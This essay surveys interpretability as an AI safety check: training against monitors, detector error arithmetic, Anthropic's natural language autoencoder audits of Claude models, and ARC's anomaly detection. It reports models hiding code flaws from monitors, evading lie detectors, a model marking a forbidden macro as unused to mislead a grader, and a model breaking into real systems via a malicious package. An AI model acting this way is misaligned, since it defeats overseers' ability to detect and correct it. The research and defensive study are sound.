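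The quality of the detector also matters. *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* describes an experiment by FAR.AI in which the training data favoured lies that a detector missed. When the detector caught fewer than about 70 percent of lies, models trained with reinforcement learning learned to evade it and lied more than 85 percent of the time. Models lied less than 25 percent of the time when the detector caught more than about 80 percent of lies, when the penalty on drift was stronger, or when DPO replaced reinforcement learning.

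Developers can use this argument only if they can estimate both drawbacks beforehand. That may be feasible for a chain of thought. Kaufmann and colleagues, whom the same essay cites, sorted pairs of rewards by whether the reward for the reasoning conflicted with the reward for the output. They correctly predicted that conflict would make the reasoning harder to monitor. Making such estimates is harder for activations, because nobody can list all the ways a large model might encode a concept.

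### Training on some proxies and keeping others

In April 2026, *Should We Train Against (CoT) Monitors?* proposed a compromise in which companies train on some strong and varied proxies and reserve others for evaluation. Companies already train on proxies, such as another model's judgement of whether an answer is helpful and harmless, and the essay credits this with making current models fairly well aligned. The reserved proxies should fail in different circumstances from those used in training, since a detector with the same blind spots would add little.

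Its best evidence for variety comes from an Anthropic study in which Claude Sonnet 3.7 learned to insert hidden flaws into code without alerting a monitor. When the monitor read only the code, the model used its reasoning to devise subtler flaws. When the monitor also read the reasoning, the model wrote arguments that the flaw was harmless. When trained against both monitors at once, the model could no longer use its reasoning to hide flaws better without alerting the monitor that read the reasoning. Both monitors read text, however, so the result may not carry over to probes.

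The risk also depends on what a developer does after detecting a fault. The essay summarises an argument by Matt MacDermott that rejecting a model differs from penalising it. In one example, 10 of 100 ways of training a model produce an aligned one, and a test for alignment is correct 90 percent of the time. If the developer trains all 100 models and then discards those that fail, 9 aligned and 9 misaligned models remain, so a model that passes has a 50 percent chance of being aligned. If the developer instead adds the test to the loss, and the test is easy to evade, every model learns to pass, and the chance that a passing model is aligned stays at 10 percent.

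The essay also suggests a gentler response than a penalty. A language model could describe the misbehaviour, extract a principle from it, and train the misbehaving model on that principle. This is close to McGrath's natural-language feedback, but needs no access to the model's features. The essay's author hopes that a broad principle would also cover disguised versions of the misbehaviour, but the essay doesn't report a test of this.

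Others have suggested that a company train against an interpretability tool only once, as the last step of training. There would then be no later training for new abilities that could rebuild the fault in a form the tool misses. The company would run its safety tests on the model from before that step, because the step weakens the tool.

### Selling the technique

Some critics did not object to experiments on small models, but feared that Goodfire would be paid to help the leading AI companies train on internals, and that this would damage the tools those companies need to check their models. Goodfire's valuation added to this suspicion, because one critic could not see how else its investors would earn their money back.

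Nanda thought this unlikely in the near future, since the leading companies have highly optimised training systems and would change them only for a large gain. A commenter under his essay asked why a company could not just add a probe's score to the reward. Nanda conceded that this would be much easier than the alternatives, because the developer can run the probe on each response after the model has written it, but he still expected it to be too much trouble without a significant gain. A commenter replied that the work would take a few days at most.

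Goodfire was cautious about training on internals in some statements and promoted it in others. Balsam and McGrath acknowledged in the interview with The Cognitive Revolution that their techniques were immature and probably should not be used on frontier models yet. McGrath also confirmed a forum commenter's reading that his essay described a research direction rather than the company's central business. Yet when Goodfire announced new funding the same month, it described its product as a "model design environment" and wrote of using interpretability "to instruct and shape models". In July it began offering training on internals to customers through a private test of Silico, a platform for training language models, and showed that they could use it to reproduce the hallucination experiment.

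After its AI systems caused security breaches inside and outside the company that summer, OpenAI became interested in Goodfire. The Information's *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’* reports that Sam Altman and other leaders spoke with Goodfire several times while staff were trying to work out why the breaches had happened. Altman was particularly interested in Cammarata's work, according to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*. Goodfire reportedly declined to be acquired because it thought it could be more valuable on its own.

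On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four outside organisations that would examine its models from within the company: Goodfire, METR, Apollo Research and Transluce. According to OpenAI's account, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Goodfire's researchers will use their platform to analyse models' internals, mainly for "training run monitoring, debugging, and alignment". OpenAI's researchers are the primary audience for the findings and will use them to make safety improvements. Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

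Mowshowitz thought this looked a lot like contract work, though he was glad OpenAI was getting more help with interpretability. The comparison with Apollo supports his view, because Apollo has agreed to publish two reports on whether OpenAI's models could work covertly against the company and whether its safeguards would detect it.

OpenAI's description neither mentions training on a model's internals nor rules it out. Debugging a training run could mean that Goodfire traces a fault to a faulty task and OpenAI repairs the task, in which case the tool influences training only in the indirect way that Mowshowitz's extended rule covers. It could also mean that OpenAI puts the reading of a feature into the reward, which is what the critics feared.

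## Interpretability as an independent check: the audits of Claude

In *The Urgency of Interpretability*, an April 2025 essay, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had argued against putting such readings into a reward. Developers normally train a model on one set of data and hold back another, the test set, to measure the result. Amodei wants the usual alignment methods to act as the training set and interpretability as the test set. Training can push a model to appear aligned without being so, and a check kept out of training is not subject to that pressure.

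Amodei concludes from this that developers should be very hesitant to train directly on features or circuits in production models. He also says they should avoid consulting the test too often during one production run, because each change they make in response leaks some information about the test into training, though much more slowly than direct training would. This second rule is in some tension with the essay's main analogy, a doctor who scans a patient, prescribes a drug and scans again to follow the treatment, because each such cycle makes the scan less independent.

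### The arithmetic of a held-out test

MacDermott's distinction between rejecting a model and penalising it comes from *Validating against a misalignment detector is very different*. Suppose half the candidate models are bad, and a detector flags 90 percent of the bad ones and 5 percent of the good ones. Out of 1,000 candidates, 50 bad models and 475 good ones pass, so the chance that a passing model is bad is 50/525, or about 9.5 percent. If the developer discards each model that fails and trains another by an unrelated method, the first to pass still has about a 9.5 percent chance of being bad, however many failed before it.

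If the developer instead penalised failure, and bad models could easily learn to evade the detector, half of the models that passed would be bad, the same share as before the test. MacDermott compares two people who each want to give a million pounds to a French speaker. One asks strangers to translate a sentence, and the first who can do it speaks French. The other puts up a poster announcing the sentence and the prize, and the first passer-by gets a chatbot to translate it.

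MacDermott acknowledges that real development falls between these cases, because developers use earlier scores to choose what to try next. A commenter added that attempts may succeed or fail together, since alignment could be easy enough for many methods to work or so hard that almost none do. The table compares independent attempts with an extreme case in which all the candidates are good or all are bad, with equal probability.

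| Failures before the first pass | Chance the passing model is bad, independent attempts | Chance it is bad, all candidates alike |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 9.5% | 9.5% |
| 1 | 9.5% | 65% |
| 2 | 9.5% | 97% |

When all the candidate models are alike, the failed audits are better evidence than the pass that follows them. A developer who ignores the failures and keeps trying will probably get a pass, because the detector has an 88 percent chance of missing at least one of 20 bad models. Anyone relying on a passed audit therefore needs to know how many earlier versions failed.

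A good test also cannot make up for poor training. If only 1 candidate model in 100 is good, 91 percent of those that pass this detector are bad. *When is it better to train on the alignment proxy*, a reply to MacDermott, likewise favours training on some measures of alignment and reserving others. Training on some measures can raise the share of good candidates, and a reserved measure can then help to identify them.

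### Turning activations into sentences

A test of this kind should be able to find problems that nobody has thought to look for, which a probe cannot do. In May 2026 Anthropic introduced a tool for this purpose, the natural language autoencoder (NLA), whose output is in English. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes an NLA as a pair of language models that both start as copies of the model under study. The verbaliser turns an activation into a few short paragraphs, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from those paragraphs alone.

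Training works as follows:

1. The researchers run text through a frozen copy of the model under study and record its activations at one layer.
2. The verbaliser writes an explanation of each activation.
3. The reconstructor turns each explanation back into an activation.
4. Reinforcement learning rewards the verbaliser for explanations that lead to accurate reconstructions, and supervised training improves the reconstructor.

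The measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

Here h is the original activation, ĥ the reconstruction, h̄ the average activation, and E an average over many examples. A reconstructor that always output the average activation would score 0, and a perfect one would score 1. Anthropic's NLAs scored 0.6 to 0.8.

This score does not require the explanations to be readable or true. The two models could develop a private code, and in some early runs the text became garbled while the score kept rising. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore asked Claude Opus 4.5 to imagine what a language model reading the text would be thinking about, and first trained both models on its summaries. They also looked for a code by paraphrasing the explanations, reordering their points and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so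 most of the information is in the plain meaning of the words. However, the summaries introduce unknown biases, because the verbaliser starts out imitating one Claude model's guesses about how language models think.

### What the tool found in Claude

Anthropic used NLAs in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. An early version of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian, Arabic or another language. In one case the prompt mentioned vodka, but the explanations referred to Russian before that word appeared. The model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed vodka to champagne. Across five such transcripts, the explanations mentioned the language of the eventual answer long before the switch, and hardly ever mentioned other foreign languages.

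The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with an answer that someone had forgotten to translate. They searched the data and found such examples. This is good corroboration because they needed the NLA only for a hint about where to look, and the faulty examples exist whether or not it is reliable.

In another case, a user asked Opus 4.6 to work out a sum with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the testers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The explanations suggested that it had calculated the answer before calling the tool and then relied on its own result. The researchers concluded that it had registered the discrepancy but not planned to deceive, because references to deception appeared only at the token where it gave the answer. They checked for the earlier calculation with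 attribution graphs, which estimate how much each sparse autoencoder feature contributes to an output. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active before the tool ran and influenced the answer more than the tool's result did.

It was harder to verify whether the model recognised that it was being tested. In one safety test, the model learns that an engineer plans to replace it and is having an affair, which it could use for blackmail. In one transcript, Opus 4.6 declined to do so and wrote nothing about a test, but an NLA explanation of its activations read, "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

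To measure this more broadly, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues took 50 random tokens from each transcript and counted the model as aware if any of the tool's 50 explanations referred to an evaluation. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports awareness in 16 percent of transcripts from a test of destructive actions while coding, although the model never mentioned it in that test. It reports awareness in 26 percent of transcripts from a popular coding benchmark and under 1 percent of real conversations.

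Since nobody can observe what the model believed, the researchers changed conditions that should affect that belief. Steering the model towards the idea that it was being tested raised the readings in all six evaluations they tried, and steering it away lowered them. They also had Claude rewrite the prompts of eleven evaluations to be more realistic, for example by turning a multiple-choice chemistry question into a message from someone who had just run the measurement. The readings fell or stayed the same in all eleven.

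These results show that the readings track something related to awareness, but not how often the tool misses it. In the blackmail test, Opus 4.6 stated its suspicion more often than the NLA detected it. The random sample of tokens often skipped the relevant passage, and even the explanations for tokens next to an explicit statement of suspicion did not mention it. An auditor could easily mistake such a miss for a clean result.

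The audit of Claude Mythos Preview produced a more worrying case. The model was told not to use macros in a training task, but it used one anyway and added the line "No_macro_used=True" to its program. According to the explanations, the model was reasoning about how to mislead a grader, though it had not written any of this reasoning down.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues studied similar behaviour in an artificial setting. They asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but the system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in NLA explanations of the activation at the end of the formula, and ran the original and edited explanations through the reconstructor. Adding the difference between the two outputs to the model's activation made odd answers more common than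 adding a random direction did, so the explanation had captured something that influenced the model's choice. The behaviour was fragile, however, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public interface.

### An audit with a known answer

In an auditing game, researchers plant a fault in a model and test whether an auditor can find it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that earlier researchers had trained to exploit the flaws of reward models and to conceal this. Its training data described a fictional Oxford study of 52 such flaws, including a preference for recipes with chocolate. Further training taught the model to exploit 47 of them. The auditor, an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, won if it discovered the motive behind this behavior.

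Anthropic reports that, without access to the target's training data, auditors won 12 to 15 percent of the time with an NLA and less than 3 percent of the time without one, even when they had other interpretability tools. The NLA's training text did not mention the fictional study, but the verbaliser began as a copy of the target, so it probably used knowledge already in the weights.

The advantage depended on the setting. The NLA did not help when auditors could search only the pretraining data, where they often tried "reward model" as a search term and found the fictional study almost at once. The NLA mainly helped auditors connect the odd habits to one cause, and did not significantly increase the number of habits they found.

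A 15 percent success rate is useful for an investigation but weak as a test. Suppose an auditor catches 15 percent of bad models and never accuses a good one. If half the candidates are bad, 46 percent of those that pass are bad, only slightly below the 50 percent expected without an audit. If repeated audits were independent, ten of them would find the fault at least once about 80 percent of the time, but someone would still have to recognise a correct report among the ten.

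### Invented explanations

Another weakness of NLAs is that their explanations contain false claims at a substantial rate, which stayed roughly the same throughout training. For example, when Opus 4.6 was completing the couplet below about a starving rabbit, the explanations correctly indicated that it had planned to rhyme with "rabbit", but one of them also quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket", which appears nowhere in the prompt.

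Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found patterns that help a reader judge whether a claim is true. Claims about a text's general theme are true more often than claims about specific details. Given a text about Korean history, the tool correctly named the dynasty but also cited a chronicle that the text did not mention. Claims that recur across several neighbouring tokens are also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from an explanation tends to damage the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the effect varies too much to establish whether any single claim is true.

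All these checks test claims about the input text, which anyone can read. The most important claims in an audit are about the model's reasoning, where the same patterns may not hold. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* warned that the verbaliser might invent thoughts by inferring what a model in that situation would probably be thinking. So Anthropic looks for recurring themes and tries to confirm them by other methods before trusting them.

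### The cybersecurity incidents

Anthropic applied NLAs to real misconduct in an assessment it published in September 2026. The assessment covered four incidents in which Claude models broke into outside systems during cybersecurity exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had given them access. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository for most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used login details that one of them leaked to enter a security company's database.

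Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated. In July, Anthropic largely accepted such statements and reported that the models seemed to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were part of the exercise. Anthropic later withdrew this explanation because it was too strong a claim to base on what a model writes about itself.

Most of the evidence against the simple explanation came from behaviour. The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 each result the original had received, one at a time, and the copies judged 79 percent of them to come from real systems. The original had clearly made that judgement in about 1 percent of its actions. In another experiment, the investigators replayed the moment when the model settled on its plan and added evidence that the network was real. The model acknowledged that the network might be real in about 88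 percent of these replays, up from about 11 percent, but it acted outside its permitted environment about as often as before. Only an explicit statement that the target was on the public internet stopped it from uploading the package by its original route.

The investigators then used two interpretability tools to check whether the model's internal state matched its statements. Of 234 actions where the model wrote that the environment was simulated, 44 had NLA explanations indicating that the environment was real, though the surrounding text expressed no doubt. The other tool, the T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a given word. Words such as "perhaps" scored high at 11.6 percent of token positions in sentences calling the environment simulated, compared with 8.2 percent in matched sentences.

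These differences are small, and some have innocent explanations. For 4 percent of the follow-up answers in which Mythos 5 said its actions were harmless, the NLA explanations repeatedly described rationalisation. But the model was writing an argument for continuing at that point, so the phrase "building a justification for continuing" might only describe the text. Anthropic calls the interpretability results inconclusive on their own. It trusts reasoning text and follow-up answers more, largely because researchers have more experience interpreting them.

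Investigating an incident after it happens is easier than the job Amodei proposed, because the investigators already know which transcript to examine. Anthropic's audits before release had not warned of misconduct this severe. The company had never run a cybersecurity exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality. An interpretability tool can read activations only in situations that somebody has set up, so auditors still have to think of the right test.

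Anthropic has since added these situations to its standard tests. In simulated versions, Mythos 5 took severely harmful actions in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 to 33 percent for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. The improvement is encouraging because Anthropic had not been tracking this kind of biased reasoning when it trained the newer models. Future models will be harder to judge by these tests because developers will now be trying to pass them.

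### What Anthropic does with the readings

Amodei's warning covers "official, high-stakes production models" and allows for experiments on other models. He urges great hesitation but does not forbid the practice. In the published audits and the incident assessment, Anthropic used NLA readings to form and test explanations, not as a reward or penalty.

The readings can still affect training indirectly. The Russian answers led researchers to faulty training data, and a developer who finds such data will want to repair it. Amodei would allow this in moderation. Repairing the data also removes a cause that people have confirmed by looking at it, so the model has little opportunity to learn to evade the tool.

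The amount of compute the NLA needs currently protects it from heavier use. It writes about 500 tokens for every activation it reads, which makes it impractical for transcripts longer than around ten thousand tokens, let alone a full reinforcement learning run. Anthropic is working to reduce the compute NLAs need, which would allow much better monitoring but also make it easier to train on the results.

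Keeping a tool out of training also takes good procedures, because a company can accidentally train on a check it meant to hold back. Redwood Research has documented such accidents with reasoning text.

### Whether the check is reliable enough

Nanda, who defends research on training with internals, also doubts the value of the independent check that opponents of such training want to protect. In *Interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI*, written partly in response to Amodei's essay, he disputes the common argument, which he once accepted, that interpretability is a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards. The auditing game and the missed statements in the blackmail test support his doubts. The tools can still be useful, but these results mean that a developer loses less by training on them than Amodei's comparison with a test set implies.

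A developer needs the detector's error rates to know how much it would give up, and measuring those rates requires models that are known to be good or bad. Researchers usually create the bad ones on purpose and call them model organisms. *The Model Organism Lottery* (Szablewski, Konar-Steenberg et al., 2026) tested whether results on such models depend on how the models were made.

The researchers gave small language models with about a billion parameters one of three harmless quirks: false beliefs about baking cakes, a preference for Italian food, or a habit of mentioning submarines in military contexts. They produced 61 models using seven training methods. Most methods added the quirk by fine-tuning a finished model. A more realistic method added the quirk to the data for one of the model's original training stages. The researchers adjusted the training so that models with the same quirk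 displayed it about equally often, since a stronger quirk would be easier to find.

Even so, the success of four interpretability tools varied widely between models with the same quirk. The variation followed few general rules. A method could make one quirk easy to read and another hard, or help one tool but not another. The more realistic method often produced models that were harder to interpret. Quirks were usually much harder still to find in models that had learned them by imitating the output of another model that had them.

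Szablewski and colleagues did not test NLAs, though one of their tools, a language model trained to answer questions about activations, is closely related. Their models were also tiny compared with Claude. But the study shows that a detection rate measured on one kind of artificial fault may be badly wrong for a fault that arises in ordinary training. If the detector in the earlier calculation catches 50 percent of naturally bad models instead of 90 percent, the share of bad models among those that pass rises from 9.5 to 34 percent, and the developer could not tell from the model organisms alone.

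### Separate tools for training and testing

Goodfire has suggested keeping both uses by training with some interpretability tools and testing with others. How well this works depends on whether the tools make the same mistakes. Suppose a model must pass two detectors, each as good as the one in the earlier calculation. If their errors are independent, 1.1 percent of the models that pass both are bad. If the second detector misses exactly the same bad models as the first, the figure stays at about 9.5 percent.

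Linear probes and sparse autoencoders both rely on the assumption that concepts correspond to directions in the activations, so both could fail if training encodes a concept in another form. NLAs may be able to read such encodings, because the verbaliser is a full language model. But they may miss information that a model cannot put into words, such as the trigger for a hidden behaviour, which other tools can sometimes detect. A probe is therefore better paired with an NLA than with another probe.

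Two very different tools can fail in the same part of a model. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained an NLA on activations two thirds of the way through the altered Haiku model, its explanations no longer mentioned the general idea of reward model flaws. Earlier researchers had likewise found no sparse autoencoder features for that idea in the later layers. Those layers may not contain the information, in which case changing the tool without changing the layer would not help.

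To measure how much the tools have in common, researchers could take a model with a known fault, train it against one tool, and test how much worse the others become at detecting the fault where it persists. Without such a result, a developer has little basis for calling one tool independent of another.

### When the reasoning text reveals less

For the past few years, developers have been able to read a model's chain of thought as a second check. As that text becomes less revealing in models such as Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra, they have to rely more on reading activations.

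Written reasoning can also mislead a monitor. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1 percent of the model's actions in the Mythos 5 transcript, because the reasoning's claims about a simulation led it to treat the actions as harmless. When the investigators removed the reasoning and left only the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50 percent. The reasoning helped in other cases. The monitor would probably have missed a similar incident with an internal research model if that model had not written about the harm it was causing.

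Less informative text also makes interpretability results harder to confirm. Anthropic's investigators relied most on written reasoning and answers to questions, and compared the NLA readings with both. If a model writes little about its reasons, investigators will have to confirm a reading by changing the model's situation and observing its behaviour, as they did when they edited the transcripts. This takes much more work, and it is hardest when the model recognises that it is being tested.

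Spoiling an internal check therefore does more harm as the reasoning text becomes less useful. If the text and the activations each provided a detector as good as the one in the calculation, with independent errors, 1.1 percent of the models that passed both would be bad. Without the text, 9.5 percent of the models that passed would be bad. If the developer then trained against the remaining detector until every model passed, the figure would be 50 percent.

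## Finding and correcting faults without a human explanation

When an auditor uses a natural language autoencoder, someone still has to read its output and judge whether to believe it. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit that does mostly theoretical work on AI safety, is looking for explanations of neural networks that don't need a human reader. An algorithm would use such an explanation to predict dangerous behaviour, and training would then use it to remove that behaviour. Eric Neyman writes in ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) that the explanation might be as large as the network itself and just as incomprehensible to a person.

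This approach still aims to explain a network completely, but not to people. If it worked, developers could correct faults nobody understood, and there would be much less practical reason to explain models to people.

### Flagging an output that has an unusual cause

ARC's founder, Paul Christiano, set out one version of the idea in November 2022, in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*. In his example, an AI model predicts what the cameras in a vault containing a diamond will show. If a thief swaps the diamond for a fake or tampers with the cameras, the model will still correctly predict a picture of a diamond, so a developer who wants to know whether the real diamond is there can't find out from the prediction.

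Christiano's method looks at what causes the prediction inside the model:

1. The developer collects situations in which the diamond appears safe and almost always is.
2. An algorithm explains, from the model's weights, why it predicts a diamond in those situations. For example, the model may represent a stable object that reflects light into the cameras.
3. When the model predicts a diamond on a new input, the algorithm checks how much of the prediction this explanation accounts for.
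4. If the explanation doesn't cover the prediction, the developer treats it as suspect. The developer might reject the plan that led to it, or shut the system down and retrain it on that case.

This method doesn't require anyone to describe camera tampering in advance. Unlike ordinary anomaly detection, which checks for unusual inputs, it checks for unusual processing, so it could flag a familiar input that the model handles in a new way.

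A real explanation would combine many mechanisms, and the training data might include a few cases of tampering. Christiano therefore proposes that the developer choose a number ε larger than the share of tampering cases in the data. Any set of mechanisms that explains at least 1 − ε of the normal behaviour counts as plausibly good. A new output passes only if every such set explains it.

Suppose the diamond appears safe in 10,000 training situations: 9,890 times because nobody tries to steal it, 109 times because a guard stops the thief, and once because of tampering. With ε at 0.1 percent, a plausibly good set can omit mechanisms that account for up to 10 situations. The method therefore flags any new case of tampering, which such a set can omit, but passes a new case of a guard stopping a thief, which it can't. If guards had stopped only 5 thieves in the training data, a set could omit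 them too, and the method would also flag new cases where a guard stops a thief.

Christiano considers this a severe problem, because people will want capable AI systems to find new solutions. Commenting on Christiano's post, Vaniver argued that in the typical important case, people want a system to act for unusual reasons. Christiano's possible remedy is a second sensor, such as a pressure plate under the diamond. If a defence keeps the diamond in place, that single cause makes both sensors agree, whereas a thief has to fool each sensor separately. ARC put this idea aside until it had a better definition of an explanation.

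Others have tried simpler detectors that do not need a human explanation. EleutherAI's *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* tested many ways of flagging unusual activations in models that had learned to behave differently in certain contexts. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks. A developer facing an unknown fault would therefore not know which detector to trust.

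### Scoring an explanation that nobody reads

A mathematical proof would be the safest kind of explanation, but Jacob Hilton argues in ARC's *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting* (2024) that proofs are too strict for large networks. A proof must account for every way the parts of a network might interact, including interactions that don't affect the behaviour. A heuristic explanation instead assumes that parts are unrelated until someone points out a relation. For example, nobody has proved that a tenth of the digits of π are zeros, but treating the digits as random gives that estimate, which can be revised if someone finds a pattern.

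Without a human reader, ARC needs another way to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Hilton proposes surprise accounting, which adds up two quantities in bits, where one bit is the surprise of a single coin toss:

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

Hilton's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates with eight true-or-false inputs. It outputs TRUE for all 256 combinations of inputs, although its gates look random.

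| What the explanation points out | Bits in the explanation | Bits remaining | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also the pattern of NOT gates | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also the pattern of AND and OR gates | 23 | 0 | 23 |

Without an explanation, each of the 256 outputs carries one bit of surprise, the same as a fair coin landing heads. An OR gate outputs TRUE for three of the four combinations of its inputs, so noticing that the last gate is an OR gate reduces the surprise of each output to log₂(4/3), or about 0.415 bits. The full pattern shows that the two halves of the circuit always compute opposite values. One of them is therefore always TRUE, so the last gate always outputs TRUE and its outputs are no longer surprising.

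A person can follow this explanation, but the score doesn't depend on anyone doing so. Hilton hopes that gradient descent could adjust the explanation of a real network to minimise total surprise while the network trains. Surprise accounting in effect applies the truth standard without people, and a persuasive explanation that predicts nothing would score badly. But the score does depend on prior assumptions. The last gate adds only one bit of surprise if AND and OR were assumed to be equally likely, and it is much less clear what to assume about a language model.

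### How far the programme has come

In 2025 ARC adopted a more measurable goal. It wants to estimate a network's average behaviour from its weights at least as accurately as it could by running the network on random inputs (sampling) with the same amount of compute. Sampling works badly for rare disasters. In Neyman's example, a catastrophe requires three independent conditions, each with a probability of one in a million, so its probability is 10⁻¹⁸. Sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs to find it, but someone who knew the structure could estimate the probability of each condition separately with about 3 million runs in total. This method relies on the conditions being independent. If they always occurred together, the true probability would be one in a million, a trillion times the estimate.

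*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) is the clearest success so far. Its method summarizes the activations at each layer with statistics such as averages and correlations, and calculates how these change from layer to layer without running the network on any inputs. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, the method beat sampling across a ten-million-fold range of compute budgets, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event whose probability was being estimated became rarer. But the networks were untrained, with random weights, and their inputs came from a simple, known distribution.

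Trained networks are much harder. In January 2026, Hilton and others at ARC released *AlgZoo*, a set of tiny trained networks to use as test cases. They more or less understood networks with up to 32 parameters. They had failed to fully understand one with 432, which finds the position of the second-largest of ten numbers, and said that matching sampling on it would be a major breakthrough. Later that year Christiano rejoined ARC as executive director, and in the comments under *Returning to ARC* he wrote that ARC still could not explain even the simplest networks to its own standard. A commenter replied that their own tool computed the 432-parameter model's accuracy exactly from its weights, but the code is private. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 percent chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete.

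Anomaly detection has made less progress. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, ARC's Michael Winer describes it as "mostly on the back burner". Winer admits to being unable to say how it would work and doubts that anyone else at ARC can.

ARC's current plan is to record the structure a model acquires as it trains, use that record to estimate the probability of catastrophe, and train the model to lower that estimate. Critics of training on internals warn against doing this. One commenter asked Christiano why a model would not learn to game the explanation, as it can learn to game behavioural tests. He answered that a deceptive model can behave perfectly in training, so penalising its behaviour there cannot distinguish it from an honest one. An estimate based on the model's mechanisms could account for what it would do outside training.

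This answer requires the explanation to capture every mechanism that matters. In the toy example with two numbers, a penalty on both h1 and h2 would leave no unpenalised number to produce the behaviour. If the explanation missed h2, training could move the behaviour there, as it moved misalignment to features missing from the list that Ustaomeroglu and Qu penalised. ARC's defence against obfuscation therefore depends on achieving its ambition of a complete explanation, and a partly successful version might not be safe to train on.

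### Training against faults that nobody has named

Latent adversarial training already lets developers correct some faults without identifying them. Ordinary adversarial training makes small changes to a model's inputs, chosen to cause mistakes, and trains the model to answer correctly anyway. The latent version makes the changes to the activations at a hidden layer:

min over θ of Σ max over δ of L(g(f(x) + δ), y), with ‖δ‖ ≤ r

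Here f is the part of the network up to that layer, g is the rest, and θ stands for the weights of both. For each input x with correct output y, an algorithm searches for the change δ, no larger than r, that makes the loss L as high as possible. Training then adjusts the weights to lower that loss.

Suppose a trojan takes effect when one hidden number exceeds 5. Ordinary images never raise this number above 2, and small changes to the pixels raise it only to 3, so attacks on the input never reveal the trojan. A change of up to 4 at the hidden layer can raise the number to 6 and set off the trojan. Training can then weaken it without anyone knowing what the trigger looks like. If the method allowed changes of only up to 2, the number would reach at most 4 and the method would miss the trojan.

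Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, tested latent adversarial training on an image classifier. They measured the trade-off between accuracy on ordinary images and accuracy under 18 kinds of attack not used in training. The method improved this trade-off 68 percent more than ordinary adversarial training did. It had the same advantage in removing trojans triggered by small pasted patches, but only a 1.5 percent advantage when the triggers were natural image features. On a text classifier, its advantage was about 1 percent.

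On Llama-2-7B, the latent method removed the same trojans better than ordinary adversarial training with one dataset but worse with another. In some settings, both methods made a trojan more entrenched. Casper and colleagues could see this only because they had planted the trojans and could test the triggers. A developer using the method on an unknown fault would have no such test and could strengthen the fault without noticing.

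Later researchers developed a targeted version that searches for changes that produce a particular harmful behaviour, but it loses some of the original appeal because someone has to name the behaviour. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) found that the latent method concentrated a model's refusal behaviour in fewer directions. This made the model harder to attack by deleting refusal directions taken from other models, but easier to attack by deleting its own. Examining the internals thus exposed a weakness that the training method could not detect. Researchers are still working on more efficient versions. *Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* (2026) tested only classifiers and left open-ended writing for later.

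### Finding the goal and replacing it

*How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment: Just Retarget the Search*, by the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth, proposes a correction method that requires understanding the model. Wentworth assumes that a capable model will contain a general search process, which takes a goal and finds ways to achieve it. He also expects the model to have an internal concept of something people would want it to pursue, such as what its user intends. A developer with excellent interpretability tools would find both and make the search process pursue that concept, much like entering a new destination in a navigation system without changing its maps.

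The developer would have to understand those two parts very well, but not the rest of the model. If the chosen concept turned out to mean the user's approval instead of the user's intention, the model would pursue approval with all its abilities.

Critics doubt that real models will contain a single search process with a replaceable goal. They also point out that the plan does not use weaker tools. For example, a tool that detects only that a model is processing information about pathogens could help with monitoring, but a developer could not use it to locate the goal. By contrast, latent adversarial training can modestly improve a model without anyone interpreting its internals, but developers cannot learn from it what was fixed.

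Software might do much of the locating that Wentworth's plan requires. Ustaomeroglu and Qu's program found harmful features by experiment, without anyone interpreting them. But people would still have to choose the new goal and decide what evidence would show that the software had found the right concept.

### What people still have to provide

Someone has to define the fault, because ARC's estimator would never report that a model is trying to do something. Christiano gives the example of a chess program that sometimes decides to play badly. The estimator would give the program a lower probability of winning those games, because its explanation would include whatever causes the bad play. To detect an attempt to seize power, he would ask how likely an investigation is to find something horribly wrong. That question fails if the model can take over without investigators noticing, and Christiano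 says that answering it would require further philosophical work.

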